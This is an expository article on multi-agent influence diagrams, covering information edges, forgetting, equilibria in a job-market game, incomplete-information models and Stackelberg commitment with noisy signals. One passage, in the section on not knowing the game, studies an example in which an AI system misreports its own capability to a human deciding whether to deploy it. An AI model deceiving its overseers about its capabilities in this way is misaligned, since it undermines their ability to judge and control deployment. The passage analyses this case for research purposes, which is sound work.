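# Recall, information edges and strategy types in multi-agent influence diagrams

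## Games drawn as graphs

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) is a directed graph that represents a game, in the technical sense of a situation where several decision-makers (agents) choose actions and each agent's payoff can depend on what the others do. The graph's nodes stand for chance events, choices and payoffs, and its arrows, called edges, show which of these depend on which.

Game theorists traditionally draw games as trees, with a branch for every possible course of play, or as tables of payoffs. A MAID can often represent the same game in a much smaller diagram, and it clearly shows what each agent knows when it acts. An edge into a decision means that the deciding agent sees the value at the edge's tail, and without that edge the agent has to choose without knowing the value. An agent's own past moves and observations are values too, so the same edges also describe memory.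 If the edge from an agent's first decision to its second is deleted, the graph may describe an agent that cannot recall what it did. Much of the theory concerns what an agent loses through such a deletion, and whether a game among forgetful agents still has a stable solution.

### A worker and a firm

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) introduce the format in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* with a job market example. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, and knows which. The worker decides whether to spend three years at university, which takes more effort if the worker is lazy. A firm then decides whether to offer the worker a job. It wants hard workers, but its automated hiring system receives only the worker's education as input.

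The MAID for this story has five nodes. The worker's temperament, T, is a *chance node* (a circle), whose value is set by nature. Whether the worker studies, S, and whether the firm makes an offer, O, are *decision nodes* (squares). The two *utility nodes* (diamonds) are U₁, the payoff to the worker (agent 1), and U₂, the payoff to the firm (agent 2). Seven edges connect the nodes. One runs from T to S and one from S to O. The worker's payoff depends on T, S and O, so each has an edge to U₁. The firm's payoff depends on T and O, so each has an edge to U₂.

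If an edge runs from one node to another, the first is a *parent* of the second. An edge into a chance node means that the probabilities at that node can vary with the parent's value, and an edge into a utility node means that the payoff is a function of the parent. In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001), which defined MAIDs, the parents of a decision node are the variables whose values the agent knows when choosing. Edges into decision nodes are called *information edges*. The job-market game has two of them, T → S and S → O. It has no edge from T to O because the firm does not know the temperament when it chooses.

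The worker gets a payoff of 5 for a job offer, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by offering a job to a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

| Temperament | University | Firm | Worker's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | Yes | Offer | 4 | 3 |
| Hard-working | Yes | Reject | −1 | −1 |
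| Hard-working | No | Offer | 5 | 3 |
| Hard-working | No | Reject | 0 | −1 |
| Lazy | Yes | Offer | 3 | −2 |
| Lazy | Yes | Reject | −2 | 0 |
| Lazy | No | Offer | 5 | −2 |
| Lazy | No | Reject | 0 | 0 |

Every chance node has a *conditional probability table*, with one row for each combination of its parents' values. Each row gives a probability to every value the node can take. T has no parents, so its table has a single row, with probability p for hard-working and 1 − p for lazy. Utility nodes also have tables, but each row gives probability 1 to a single number. The decision nodes S and O have no tables until the agents supply them. This distinguishes a MAID from a *Bayesian network*, the standard graph for reasoning about uncertain events, in which every node has a table from the start.

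A MAID consists of a set of agents, a directed acyclic graph (one in which no directed path leads back to its starting node), and a conditional distribution for every non-decision variable. The graph's nodes are chance, decision and utility variables, each with finitely many possible values. Each decision and utility variable belongs to one agent, and an agent's total utility is the sum of its utility variables.

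### Policies, expected utility and equilibrium

A *decision context* is one combination of values of a decision's parents, which are what the agent observes. The worker has two contexts, "hard-working" and "lazy", and the firm has two, "studied" and "did not study". A *decision rule* gives a probability distribution over the available actions for every context, including contexts that never occur, so it has the form of a conditional probability table. A rule that never randomises is *pure*. Each agent here has two contexts and two actions, and therefore four pure decision rules. The worker's are to study always, never, only if hard-working, or only if lazy.

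An agent's decision rules, one for each of its decision nodes, make up its *policy*, and the policies of all the agents make up a *policy profile*. Policies of this sort are *behavioural*: the agent randomises separately at each decision. (The alternative is a mixed policy, a single random draw of a whole plan before play begins. For agents with one decision apiece, as here, the two lead to the same outcomes.)

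Once every agent has chosen a policy, the blank tables are full and the MAID has become a Bayesian network. The probability of any complete course of play is then a product with one factor per node:

Pr(t, s, o) = Pr(t) × π₁(s | t) × π₂(o | s)

Here t, s and o are values of T, S and O, π₁ and π₂ are the worker's and the firm's decision rules, and the vertical bar means "given". The product omits the utility nodes, which would contribute only factors of 1 because t, s and o determine the payoffs. In a larger MAID the product has the same form, with a table entry for every chance and utility node and a decision-rule entry for every decision node, each conditional only on that node's parents.

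The firm's factor does not contain t because the graph has no edge from the worker's temperament to the firm's decision. So, whatever policies the agents choose, someone who already knows that the worker studied learns nothing more about the worker's temperament from hearing that the firm made an offer, since the firm saw only the worker's education.

An agent's *expected utility* under a policy profile is its average payoff, with each course of play weighted by its probability. For the worker:

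EU₁(π₁, π₂) = Σ Pr(t, s, o) × U₁(t, s, o), summed over all values of t, s and o

Suppose that half of all workers are hard-working, so p = 1/2, and that the agents play as follows. A lazy worker never studies. A hard-working one studies with probability 1/2. The firm always makes an offer to a worker who studied, and makes one with probability 4/5 to a worker who did not. Five of the eight courses of play then have positive probability:

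- hard-working, studied, offer: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4, and the worker gets 4
- hard-working, did not study, offer: 1/2 × 1/2 × 4/5 = 1/5, and the worker gets 5
- hard-working, did not study, rejection: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/20, and the worker gets 0
- lazy, did not study, offer: 1/2 × 1 × 4/5 = 2/5, and the worker gets 5
- lazy, did not study, rejection: 1/2 × 1 × 1/5 = 1/10, and the worker gets 0

The worker's expected utility is 1/4 × 4 + 1/5 × 5 + 2/5 × 5 = 4. The firm's expected utility is 1/2, calculated from the same five probabilities and the firm's column of the table.

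These policies form a *Nash equilibrium*, a profile in which no agent can raise its own expected utility by changing only its own policy. Checking each context confirms this. A hard-working worker gets 5 − 1 = 4 by studying and an average of 4/5 × 5 = 4 by not studying, so it does equally well by tossing a coin. A lazy worker would get 3 by studying and gets 4 by not studying. A worker who studied must be hard-working, so the firm prefers an offer, worth 3, to a rejection, worth −1. A worker who did not study is hard-working with probability (1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3. An offer is then worth 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 2 = −1/3, and a rejection is worth 1/3 × (−1) = −1/3, so the firm does equally well by making offers at a rate of 4/5. The worker's coin toss makes the firm indifferent, and the firm's rate of 4/5 makes the hard-working worker indifferent.

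The check assumes that both agents know p and the payoffs, and that each is correct about the other's decision rule. The firm's figure of 1/3 comes from the worker's rule, and a different rule would have given a different figure.

Hammond and colleagues list the game's other equilibria at p = 1/2. In one, no worker studies and the firm makes an offer to everyone who did not study; the worker gets 5. In another, every worker studies and gets an offer, which gives the worker 7/2 on average. This second equilibrium depends on how the firm would respond to a worker without a degree, even though no such worker appears. If the firm would make that worker an offer with probability q, a lazy worker would get 5q on average by skipping university and 3 by going, so q must be at most 3/5. The firm gets 1/2 in all three equilibria. Making an offer to everybody is worth 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 2 = 1/2, and no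 other rule does better in any of the three.

### The same game as a tree

The *game tree*, or extensive form, of the same story opens with a chance move that settles temperament. It branches into two nodes for the worker, then four for the firm, one for each combination of temperament and education, and ends in eight leaves with the eight pairs of payoffs from the table. The tree alone would let the firm act differently at each of its four nodes, but the firm cannot do this because it does not see temperament. Game theorists therefore group nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart into *information sets*, and the player must use the same probabilities at every node in a set. The firm's two nodes after "studied" form one information set and its two nodes after "did not study" form another, while each of the worker's nodes is in a set by itself. The older meaning of *recall* applies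 to these trees. Detwarasiti and Shachter (2005), in *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis*, trace the condition of perfect recall to Kuhn's work of 1953. Under this condition, a player at each decision still knows all their earlier observations and choices. A player has forgotten something when one of their information sets contains nodes that follow different earlier moves of their own.

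A MAID and a game tree can each be converted into the other. To get a tree from a MAID, Koller and Milch put the variables in an order that respects the edges, split on each variable in turn, and place two nodes for the same decision in one information set exactly when the decision's parents have the same values at both. Information sets in the tree then correspond to decision contexts in the MAID, and every policy profile gives the agents the same expected utilities in both. Converting the tree to a MAID requires information that the tree lacks. Someone who knows the story must supply the fact that the worker's two nodes are both the choice of whether to study before they can be merged into the single node S.

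For a game this small, it makes little difference whether we draw a tree or a MAID. The choice matters more in Koller and Milch's road example, in which people own plots along both sides of a road that a crew is building from north to south. As the road reaches each plot, its owner decides what to build there. The owner knows how suitable the land is and, of the other plots, can see only the two immediately to the north. Each decision therefore has at most three parents, so the MAID grows in proportion to the number of plots, while the tree grows exponentially. With 34 plots and three types of building, the tree has 3⁶⁸ endpoints, roughly 3 × 10³². Koller and Milch found an equilibrium in about an hour and 21 minutes by breaking the MAID into small games and solving them one after another.

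A MAID is not always smaller than the game tree. When the available moves depend heavily on what has happened before, a tree can omit the branches that cannot occur, and Koller and Milch acknowledge that a naive MAID for such a game can be exponentially larger. According to Hammond and colleagues, a MAID never takes more space than the game tree if its conditional tables are stored as small trees.

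### Decision rules as nodes

A MAID has a node, S, for what the worker does, but none for how the worker would choose in each context. The *mechanised graph* adds one by giving every variable an extra parent that stands for the distribution or rule governing that variable. For a decision, this parent is called a *decision-rule node*. In the job-market game, Π₁ is the new parent of S and Π₂ is the new parent of O. The value of S is an action, such as "study", while the value of Π₁ is a whole rule, such as "study if hard-working, otherwise stay away". Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, interpret the edge from a decision-rule node to its decision as one independent draw from the rule's distribution.

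Knowing the value of S and knowing the value of Π₁ can lead to different conclusions, as the three equilibria show. If an observer learns only that the worker studied, this rules out the equilibrium in which nobody studies but leaves the other two. The worker's expected payoff is 4 in the equilibrium where only hard-working people study and all of them get offers, and 7/2 in the other. If the observer instead learns that the worker's *rule* is to study always, only one equilibrium fits, and the expected payoff is 7/2. Hammond and colleagues use this pair of questions to justify the extra nodes. A mechanised graph can also have edges between decision-rule nodes, for when the best choice of one rule depends on another.

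### From influence diagrams to causal games

Influence diagrams originally had a single decision-maker. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date their invention to the mid-1970s and recall that one diagram replaced awkward decision trees. The product formula is older. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, notes that people usually credit it to Wright in the 1920s and Good in 1961, and says the first full description came from Howard and Matheson's work with colleagues.

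For a long time, influence diagrams followed a convention called *no forgetting*. Zhang's *A Computational Theory of Decision Networks* (1994) defines this graphically as the requirement that a decision node and all of its parents also be parents of every later decision. Information available earlier should therefore also be available later, which is reasonable for one careful person. Zhang points out that the convention fits badly when several people cooperate, each making some of the decisions, and cannot easily share what they know. Detwarasiti and Shachter add that the original diagrams could represent imperfect recall, and that the assumption was introduced only for solving them.

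The convention also made it unclear what a missing edge meant. Lauritzen and Nilsson (2001) observe in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* that in traditional influence diagrams, the relation between a decision's parents and what the decision-maker actually knew was complicated and varied from author to author. They dropped the convention, made the parents of a decision exactly the variables whose values the decision-maker knows and takes into account, and called the result the limited memory influence diagram.

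Koller and Milch published MAIDs in the same year, and a fuller journal version, Koller and Milch (2003), appeared in *Games and Economic Behavior*. They write that others had seen the possibility of a multi-agent diagram at least fifteen years earlier, but that the idea had been mostly neglected since. Their definition allows a decision to have any set of parents, so agents can forget. However, their proof that the solution method finds a Nash equilibrium assumes perfect recall.

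The *causal games* of Hammond and colleagues (2023) are MAIDs whose edges also represent cause and effect, so one can ask what would happen if somebody outside the game forced the worker to go to university, with or without the firm's knowledge. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, still describe practical use of such models as limited. Earlier work on MAIDs had relied on perfect recall, or on a weaker condition called sufficient recall. Fox and colleagues (2023) asked what happens to the games when agents have neither.

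## What an information edge says and what its absence says

An account of forgetting has to begin with what an edge into a decision means and what follows when there is none.

Let X be a variable, D a decision, and w the values of D's parents other than X. If the graph has the edge X → D, the decision rule at D has the form π(d | x, w), so it may give different probabilities for different values of X. If the edge is missing, the rule has the form π(d | w), so for a given w it must give the same probabilities whatever X is. That is, π(d | x, w) = π(d | x′, w) for all x and x′.

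An information edge from X lets the agent use X but doesn't require it to, since a rule that ignores X is still legal. Milch and Koller (2008) point out in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* that deleting an information edge leaves the agent with a subset of its old rules, and that every policy profile still available gives the same expected utilities as before. That subset can be small. A decision with d actions and n two-valued parents has d^(2ⁿ) pure rules (*Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Representations of Games*). The firm in the job-market game has 4 pure rules because it sees education. It would have 2 if it saw nothing about the worker, and 16 if it saw temperament as well as education.

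Deleting an edge cannot destroy an equilibrium whose rules remain legal, because it only reduces the alternatives each agent can switch to. It can create new equilibria, though. In the job-market game without the edge T → O, one equilibrium has no worker studying and the firm making an offer to everyone who did not study. With the edge, this is no longer an equilibrium, because the firm would gain by rejecting lazy workers. It gets 0 from rejecting a lazy worker and −2 from hiring one, so its expected payoff would rise from 1/2 to 3/2.

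### Learning about a variable without seeing it

The firm sees education, which temperament influences. Suppose again that half of all workers are hard-working. Let a hard-working worker study with probability 3/4 and a lazy one with probability 1/4. (These rules are not part of an equilibrium, but they keep the arithmetic simple.) Then 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 of all workers are hard-working and studied, and 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 are lazy and studied. Bayes' rule divides the first figure by the sum of the two:

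Pr(hard-working | studied) = (3/8) ÷ (3/8 + 1/8) = 3/4

The same calculation for workers who did not study gives 1/4.

If the firm thinks a worker is hard-working with probability m, an offer is worth 3m − 2(1 − m) and a rejection is worth −m, so an offer is better when m is above 1/3. The firm should therefore hire those who studied and turn away those who did not, which earns it 1/2 × (3/4 × 3 − 1/4 × 2) − 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/4. A firm that saw nothing would make everyone an offer and earn 1/2, and a firm that saw temperament itself would earn 3/2. Without an information edge from temperament, the firm can still learn about temperament from whether the worker studied, but it cannot treat a lazy graduate differently from a hard-working one.

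How much the firm learns depends on the worker's decision rule:

| How workers come to study | Pr(hard-working), studied | Pr(hard-working), did not study |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-working 3/4, lazy 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Hard-working 1/2, lazy never | 1 | 1/3 |
| Everyone studies | 1/2 | undefined |
| Nobody studies | undefined | 1/2 |
| A lottery picks half of all workers | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The undefined entries come from dividing zero by zero. In the equilibrium where everyone studies, no worker lacks a degree, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the firm believes about a worker without one. The lottery comes from Hammond and colleagues, who imagine that an outsider imposes it and the firm knows this. A degree is then not evidence of anything, so the firm makes everyone an offer, and the worker gets 17/4 on average.

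Koller and Milch make the same point with a card game. One player looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees only the bet. The bet is evidence about the card, but the second player has to know the first player's betting rule to interpret it.

The graph alone can sometimes show that an agent has no evidence about a variable. Suppose we delete the edge T → S, so that workers choose without knowing their temperament. Temperament and education still affect the worker's payoff, but the firm does not see that payoff, and an unseen common effect carries no information from one cause to the other. Whatever rules the agents use, the firm's belief about temperament stays at 1/2.

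### Seeing a variable and having no use for it

In Koller and Milch's *Tree Killer* example, Alice wants a view of the sea and considers poisoning a tree that belongs to her neighbour Bob. Bob cannot tell whether she did it, but he sees whether the tree is sick and can call a tree doctor. A sick tree is evidence of poisoning, but Bob doesn't need that inference to decide about the doctor, because poison affects the tree's survival only by making it sick, which he can see. An edge from the poisoning to Bob's decision would allow him more decision rules but would not raise his payoff.

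An information edge can also have no effect on an agent's decision. Milch and Koller describe a film star who wants to avoid a robot fan and a robot that wants to eat wherever the star eats. Each chooses between two restaurants without seeing the other's choice. Both see which restaurant has the prettier sign, but neither cares about signs. In the only equilibrium, each picks either restaurant with probability 1/2, whichever sign is prettier.

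You could not tell whether those edges exist by watching the robot and the star choose, because an agent that ignores the sign behaves exactly like one that cannot see it. But if the robot started going to the restaurant with the prettier sign, the star could avoid it every time by going to the other one, provided the star has the edge. Whether an agent can ignore an observation without loss therefore depends partly on how the others use it, and the relevance graph helps to settle such cases.

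### Noisy, partial and occasional observations

A plain information edge always gives the agent the exact value of a variable. To model a noisy or incomplete observation, we add a chance node for what the agent actually receives and run the information edge from that node. The textbook's example has two agents who might each call the fire department. Neither sees the fire, but each has its own unreliable alarm, so edges run from the fire to the two alarms and from each alarm to that agent's decision. If both call, the calls may interfere and neither may get through, so each agent also has to guess whether the other's alarm is sounding.

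The added node's table specifies how informative the observation is. For a partial observation, the table contains only zeros and ones. For example, if workers could study for zero to three years and the firm saw only whether they had finished, a "finished" node would have the value "yes" for three years and "no" for fewer, so the firm could not tell one year from two.

For an observation that the agent makes only sometimes, the added node gets an extra value meaning "nothing arrived", which we can call *blank*. Suppose the lottery decides who studies, so that education is uninformative, and the firm asks for a letter of reference, R. A quarter of all letters go missing. Those that arrive are right about temperament four times in five. The edges are T → R and R → O, and R has this table:

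| Temperament | Good letter | Bad letter | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Lazy | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

After a good letter, the firm's probability that the worker is hard-working is 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.8. After a bad letter it is 0.2, and after a blank it is 0.5. The firm makes an offer when this probability is above 1/3, so it makes an offer after a good letter or a blank and rejects the worker after a bad letter. A good letter arrives with probability 0.375 and gives the firm an expected utility of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2. A bad letter is equally likely and gives −0.2, and a blank gives 0.5. The firm's overall expected utility is therefore 0.375 × 2 − 0.375 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. It would be 0.5 with no letters and 0.9 if no letters were lost in the post.

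The blank was uninformative here because letters went missing at the same rate for everybody, but a blank can be evidence. If letters went missing for a quarter of hard-working applicants and three quarters of lazy ones, perhaps because the lazy applicants' referees preferred not to write, a blank would lower the firm's probability that the applicant is hard-working to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75) = 1/4. That is below the cut-off, so the firm should reject a worker when no letter comes.

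Sometimes the agent decides whether to get information, and the standard example is an oil prospector who can pay for a seismic test before deciding whether to drill. In *Information/Relevance Influence Diagrams* (2013), the test result has the values "open", "closed" and "no result", and it depends on the oil and the choice of test. When the prospector skips the test, "no result" has probability 1. We can treat the firm's letter in the same way by adding an earlier decision K, whether to ask for a letter, and an edge K → R. In the first version of the example, a letter raises the firm's payoff from 0.5 to 0.8, so the firm should ask whenever asking costs less than 0.3.

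The drawback is that the diagram then contains decision contexts that cannot occur. If the firm sees both K and R, two of the six combinations are impossible, because a letter that nobody asked for can be neither good nor bad. *Solving Asymmetric Decision Problems with Influence Diagrams* (2013) describes a purchase problem with two optional tests. The second test has its own "no result" value, and one kind of second test is available only after a particular first one. Many combinations of tests and results are impossible there. A decision rule formally needs a row for each of them, although these rows cannot affect anybody's payoff.

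If letters never went missing, a firm that saw R could work out whether it had asked even without the edge K → O, because a blank would mean it had not. Once letters can go missing, a blank could also mean that the firm asked and the letter was lost, so the firm needs the edge to know which.

### Not knowing the game

The firm does not know a worker's temperament, but it knows the game's probabilities and payoffs. A missing edge hides the value of one variable from an agent who otherwise understands the whole diagram. In *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, Gal and Pfeffer (2014) list the assumptions of the classical approach to games: all agents know the game's structure, actions and payoffs, have correct and mutually consistent beliefs about it, reason in the same way, and maximise expected utility. Hammond and colleagues adopt only the assumptions about the tables, and note that relaxing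 them brings complications they do not address.

A missing information edge can often represent an agent's uncertainty about the game. Suppose the firm is unsure whether university costs a lazy worker 2 or 6. We add a chance node for the cost, with edges to the worker's decision and payoff but none to the firm's decision. John Harsanyi introduced this method in the 1960s for games in which players are unsure of one another's payoffs. It requires a *common prior*, meaning that all agents assign the same initial probabilities to the possible games and differ only in what they have since observed.

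Gal and Pfeffer build a more flexible network in which each node is itself a MAID, representing one way an agent might be thinking. In their example, two baseball managers know that experts have recommended a particular play to each of them. Each manager thinks the other will follow the experts with probability 0.7 and will otherwise respond optimally to his or her own beliefs. The format distinguishes an agent's best strategy from what the agent will actually do. It can represent the same situations as Harsanyi's games, sometimes in exponentially less space.

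Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, drop the common prior. Their model has a set of *subjective MAIDs*, one of which is true. Each consists of an ordinary MAID and, for every agent, a probability distribution over the whole set. Because subjective MAIDs themselves contain beliefs, the model also covers what one agent believes about another's beliefs, and so on without end. The only restriction is that agents know their own beliefs. An ordinary MAID is the special case where every agent is certain of the true model.

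In their running example, an AI system wrongly believes that an information edge is missing. A human is deciding whether to deploy the system, whose capability is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The AI reports its capability, truthfully or not, and the human sees both the report and the true capability. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying. The AI gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. But the AI mistakes this for a test of dangerous capabilities, in which there is no edge from the true capability to the human's decision, and the human gets 1 for deploying a weak system and −5 for deploying a strong one.

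In the imagined game, always reporting "low" is a good plan. A human who heard "low" every time would expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from deployment and would deploy. In the real game the plan fails one time in ten, when the capability is high and the human can see that the report is false. The AI expects a payoff of 1 but averages 0.8, whereas honest reporting would have earned it 1. The resulting behaviour is not an equilibrium of either game.

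No common prior could produce these beliefs. The AI gives the true game zero probability under both models, so any prior behind its beliefs would also have to give that game zero probability, and then the human could not be certain of it. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that their model is equivalent to a version of game trees with incomplete information. They also prove that a Nash equilibrium exists if the set of models is finite, every variable has finitely many values and all agents have perfect recall.

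They also argue that Nash equilibrium is a poor prediction in this setting. The human's policy must cover the contexts of the imagined game as well, which the human is certain never arise. Any behaviour there, even tossing a coin, is therefore a best response for the human. An equilibrium can include that coin toss, but the AI has no reason to expect it, because it believes that the imagined game is real and the human is rational.

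Their alternative, *recursive best response*, stops the chain of beliefs at a finite depth. At the bottom, an agent takes the others' policies as given and solves a single-agent problem. The agent one level up then expects the resulting policy and responds to it, and the process repeats until it reaches the true game. In the example, the recursion starts from the AI's assumption that the human expects a truthful report. The human would then deploy after "low", so the AI always reports "low". The real human anticipates this, checks the report against the true capability and deploys only when they match.

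This answer depends on the assumption at the end of the chain of beliefs. If the AI thought the human expected every report to be false, the same steps would lead the human to deploy only after "high" and the AI to always report "high". The method makes each agent rational given its beliefs, but the modeller still has to choose the belief where the chain stops.

### One missing edge, several causes

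Agents can lack an information edge for different reasons. In an example from Fox and colleagues, a self-driving taxi offers a passenger a discount depending on whether it has met its quota of journeys. The passenger has no edge from the quota because that information is private to the taxi. In Koller and Milch's road example, the owner of a plot has no edge from the plots far to the north because they are too far away to see. The firm in the job-market game lacks the edge from temperament because nobody built that input into its hiring system. An agent may also lack an edge from something it once saw or did because it has forgotten it.

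Fox and colleagues add two more cases. A team whose members cannot communicate, when treated as a single agent, acts like one person with gaps in memory. In a *Markov game*, where play moves through a series of states, modellers often require policies that respond only to the current state, so they choose to leave out the edges from earlier states.

Why an edge is missing makes no difference to expected utilities, since the legal decision rules and the payoffs are the same. It does affect how the edge could be restored. A disclosure law could let passengers see the quota, whereas a forgetful agent needs a written note. The cause can also affect what an agent could have arranged beforehand, because someone who expects to forget may be able to settle on a plan while still knowing everything.

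The ordinary graph also doesn't show how much an agent has forgotten. If there is no edge between two of an agent's own decisions, the agent may have forgotten what it chose the first time, or it may not know whether it has already made a decision. Fox and colleagues draw both cases with the same chance, decision and utility nodes and the same edges between them. Only the mechanised graph distinguishes them, by showing whether the two decisions have separate decision-rule nodes or share one.

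## Move order and commitment between agents

Information edges can also run from one agent's decision to another's, and these edges determine who moves first in the game. A MAID does not represent the time at which decisions are made. If one agent chooses on Monday and another chooses on Friday without seeing Monday's choice, the graph has no edge between the two decisions, and the agents are playing a *simultaneous* game.

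The conversion from a MAID to a game tree shows why the dates of decisions make no difference. Koller and Milch's procedure accepts any order of the variables that respects the edges, so if no directed path connects two decisions, either can come first in the tree. The second mover chooses without knowing the first move, so all of the second mover's nodes lie in one information set. Both orders allow the same policies and give the same expected utilities.

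An agent cannot observe a decision that has not yet been made, so a modeller cannot draw an information edge from a later decision to an earlier one. Two decisions also cannot each have an edge from the other, because a MAID has no directed cycles.

In a *Stackelberg game*, one agent (the *leader*) acts, and another (the *follower*) sees that action before choosing its own. The game is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed two firms choosing how much to produce.

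### One game with and without an edge

Models of leadership usually assume both that one agent moves first and that the next agent sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, separates the two assumptions. In the example, a leader and a follower each choose S or C:

| Leader | Follower | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | S | 5 | 2 |
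| S | C | 3 | 1 |
| C | S | 6 | 3 |
| C | C | 4 | 4 |

S stands for Stackelberg and C for Cournot. In Cournot's model, the two producers choose at the same time. The MAID has a decision node L for the leader and a decision node F for the follower, and both have edges to each agent's utility node. The games below differ in what the follower sees before choosing.

Without an edge L → F, the leader should choose C whatever it expects the follower to do. C gives the leader 6 rather than 5 if the follower chooses S, and 4 rather than 3 if the follower chooses C. The follower can work this out, and its best reply to C is C, which gives it 4 rather than 3. In the only equilibrium, both choose C and get 4, even if the leader moves long before the follower.

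With the edge, the follower can respond separately to each of the leader's actions. Its best response to S is S (2 rather than 1), and its best response to C is C (4 rather than 3). The leader therefore gets 5 from S and 4 from C, so it chooses S.

The follower now gets 2, half of what it got when it saw nothing. An information edge can therefore hurt the agent that receives it, even though the agent is free to ignore what it sees. The follower would like the leader to believe that it will choose C whatever the leader does. That policy is part of a second Nash equilibrium, in which the leader chooses C because switching to S would give it only 3. But if the leader did switch, the follower would lose 1 by sticking to its policy. A stricter standard, *subgame perfect equilibrium*, excludes such threats by requiring agents to respond optimally even to moves that nobody makes in equilibrium.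 Only the outcome that gives the leader 5 meets this standard.

Moving first can also be a disadvantage if the other agent sees the move. In the earlier example, the film star wants to avoid the robot fan, and each picks one of two restaurants. If neither sees the other's choice, the star escapes half the time. If the robot sees where the star has gone, it follows, and the star never escapes.

### When the follower can misread the leader

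If the follower sees the leader's action through a signal that is wrong with a small probability ε, a noisy observation node replaces the direct edge in the MAID. Bagwell found that even a slight error removes the leader's advantage.

The leader has two pure policies. If the leader always chooses S, the follower can be certain of S before any signal arrives, so the follower treats a signal of C as an error and chooses S after either signal. The leader could then switch to C and get 6 instead of 5, so this is not an equilibrium. If the leader always chooses C, the follower likewise treats a signal of S as an error and chooses C after either signal. The leader then gets 4 and would get only 3 from switching to S, so this is an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium in pure policies for any ε between 0 and 1/2.

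The error also affects whether the follower loses by refusing to react. When the follower saw the leader's action perfectly, choosing C after S meant giving up a payoff of 1. Once signals can be wrong, choosing C after an S signal is the best response to a leader who always chooses C.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that the result depends on considering only pure policies. If the leader randomises, the signal gives the follower real information, and there is an equilibrium in which the leader gets almost 5. We can derive it in three steps.

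If the follower thinks the leader chose S with probability b, its expected payoff is 2b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − b from S and b + 4(1 − b) = 4 − 3b from C. It prefers S when b is above 1/2 and is indifferent at 1/2.

Next, let the leader choose S with probability x. The probability that the leader chooses S and the signal wrongly reads C is xε. The probability that the leader chooses C and the signal correctly reads C is (1 − x)(1 − ε). The follower is indifferent after a signal that reads C if these probabilities are equal, which requires x = 1 − ε. At this x, after a signal that reads S, the follower believes that the leader chose S with probability greater than one half, and so chooses S.

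Finally, the leader has to be willing to randomise. Let r be the probability that the follower chooses S after a signal that reads C. If the leader chooses S, the follower chooses S with probability (1 − ε) + εr. If the leader chooses C, the follower chooses S with probability ε + (1 − ε)r. The leader always gains 2 when the follower chooses S rather than C, and it gains 1 by choosing C itself. It is indifferent if choosing S makes the follower's S more likely by exactly 1/2:

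(1 − 2ε)(1 − r) = 1/2, so r = (1 − 4ε) ÷ (2 − 4ε)

The leader's expected payoff is then 5 − ε/(1 − 2ε), which approaches 5 as the errors become rare.

| Error rate ε | Leader chooses S | Follower chooses S after a signal reading C | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.49 | 4.99 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.375 | 4.875 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.17 | 4.67 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0 | 4.50 |

This equilibrium disappears when the signal is wrong more than 25% of the time. Even if the follower always acts on the signal, the follower's response then depends too little on the leader's choice to make up for the 1 that the leader gives up by choosing S. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed every equilibrium of the example with game theory software and found the same limit. At 99% accuracy there are three equilibria: the pure one, the one that gives the leader nearly 5,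 and another in which the leader chooses S only 1% of the time and gets about 4.01.

So the theory allows the leader to get roughly 4 or roughly 5, and choosing between them takes a further argument. Van Damme and Hurkens show that a theory of equilibrium selection picks the equilibrium near 5. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, ran the game with students for money. Their payoffs differed from Bagwell's but lead to the same formulas for x and r. Forty students played with a perfect signal, forty with a 1% error rate and forty with a 10% error rate, for five rounds with a new partner each round.

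With 1% errors, 13 of 20 leaders chose S in the first round and 19 of 20 did in the fifth. With 10% errors, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a further session of ten rounds with 10% errors, it rose from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11. In the pure equilibrium, followers ignore the signal and choose C, but followers chose C only 16 of the 212 times they saw the signal S.

The experiment is strong evidence against the pure equilibrium as a prediction for experienced players. It is weaker evidence for the mixed equilibrium, which also predicts what followers do after a signal of C, because most leaders chose S and few followers received that signal. Huck and Müller give a simpler explanation than either equilibrium, which is that followers mostly believed the signal and leaders learned that they did.

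Huck and Müller also connect their finding to earlier evidence that people may favour whoever physically moves first, even when timing is irrelevant in theory. If a game has several equilibria, timing might then influence which one people settle on. It cannot do this in Bagwell's game without an information edge, because that game has only one equilibrium.

How far the reply extends beyond this example depends on the payoffs. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proves that for generic payoffs (roughly, payoffs without exact coincidences), at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without errors is close to an equilibrium outcome of the games with small errors. *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009) describes a case where this fails. The leader has to buy an essential input from a supplier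 who sets the price, and no mixed equilibrium with small errors comes close to the outcome under perfect observation.

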